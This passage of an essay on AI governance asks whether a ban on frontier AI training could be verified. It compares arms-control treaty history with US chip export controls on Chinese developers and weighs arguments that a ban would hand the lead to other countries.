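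Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Governments accepted inspectors anyway, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. By the late 1970s, military satellites were hard to tell from civilian ones, and inspecting them would have revealed much more about a country's forces. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Among technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, the only clear agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated.

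Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in that group. A military model may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and letting foreign inspectors read that code could expose a government's other weapons and its companies' products. Scharre and Lamberth add that a government could change the software as soon as the inspectors left, which is far easier than building a missile. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how countries use such technologies instead, although that means acting only after someone has broken the rules.

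Their result rests on a handful of cases in each group, and it concerns whether governments can design a workable agreement, not whether development slows. It also assumes that inspectors have to tell military AI from civilian AI, whereas a ban on all very large training runs would only require them to tell large runs from small ones. AI that needs 12,900 chips in one place is more like a warship, which many countries have managed to count from a distance. Inspectors would lose that advantage if the same model needed only 60 chips.

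### Treaties without inspectors

Even where inspection is possible, governments often do without it. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40% had no oversight. The others let members raise concerns, required them to report on themselves or, at the strictest level, gave an independent body the right to check compliance.

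Governments concluded 17 agreements of the strictest kind in the 1990s, including the Chemical Weapons Convention with its factory inspections, but none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs rivals who fear undetected cheating but trust each other enough to let inspectors in.

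A count like this gives a small regional agreement the same weight as a nuclear treaty. A treaty can also hold without inspectors, as the one on blinding lasers mostly has. But inspectors matter most when a treaty is tempting and easy to break in secret, as an AI treaty would be.

Wan and colleagues are more hopeful about the approach that produced the cluster munitions treaty, in which willing governments set a deadline and went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. That approach could establish a norm against autonomous weapons. But a treaty without the United States and China would do much less to limit frontier training, because the leading developers work in those countries.

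### Chinese developers and American chips

American controls on selling chips to China are the closest thing to a test of whether AI development can move beyond the reach of a ban. The controls don't ban AI development, and Chinese companies work openly with their government's support, so the test is biased toward showing that development can move. If these companies struggle without the best chips, a group working in secret should struggle more.

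Under earlier controls, Chinese developers could still use Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia without importing any. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. The work had moved abroad, but American suppliers still had some influence there.

The United States moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Computing power counts as significant above the equivalent of about 760 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, which together could perform roughly 10^25 operations in a year. The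 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

People familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told Reuters that it usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model of about three trillion parameters in November. Better safeguards against distillation at the American companies had already delayed the model, and the new rule could push its release into 2027.

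These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's is a forecast about a complete cut-off that has not happened. A company may also exaggerate the harm in the hope of getting a rule softened. Still, the rule shows early signs of affecting demand. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October.

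Z.AI also found a partial substitute. On 23 November it released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and it says a new design lets this model match others three or four times its size. Chip controls may have encouraged such work, as the arms embargo encouraged domestic substitutes in South Africa. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that export controls could also encourage Chinese chipmaking. Huawei now sells its own AI chips, but Chinese chips apparently can't fully replace Nvidia's, since the loss of overseas data centres delays Moonshot. The controls seem to slow Chinese developers today, but they may also reduce American influence over them later.

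### Who would be left

Opponents of a ban argue that it would give the lead to less careful developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He wants to slow development instead, through legal speed limits and continued controls on chip exports to China. A ban would close his company, so he has an obvious interest in opposing it, although he is also asking for limits on his own business.

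The argument is strongest if a ban covers the United States but not China. Chinese companies would lose the American models they learn from but keep their own engineers, customers and government support. They would also have no foreign competitor ahead of them. An American lead of months would disappear quickly, and American regulators would have no say in the new leader's safeguards.

The argument that development would continue in secret or abroad is much weaker against a ban that both governments enforce. Its supporters reply that a hidden laboratory could not buy chips openly, recruit well-known researchers, learn from millions of customers or copy better models, so everyone would slow down, including those who broke the ban. China's experience supports this, since even companies that operate openly with state backing expect long delays when they lose part of their computing power. But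 this reply depends on both governments wanting to enforce the ban on themselves, and the Soviet government itself broke the biological weapons treaty it was supposed to enforce.

The two sides also disagree about what a delay is worth. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), suggests that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make models safer. By that standard, a ban might be worthwhile even if hidden developers defeated it after 2.6 years. A critic of the monitoring plans argues in the LessWrong discussion that if secret projects need less computing than planners assumed, a pause cannot last as long. Governments would then need to know in advance what they want to finish before the pause ends.
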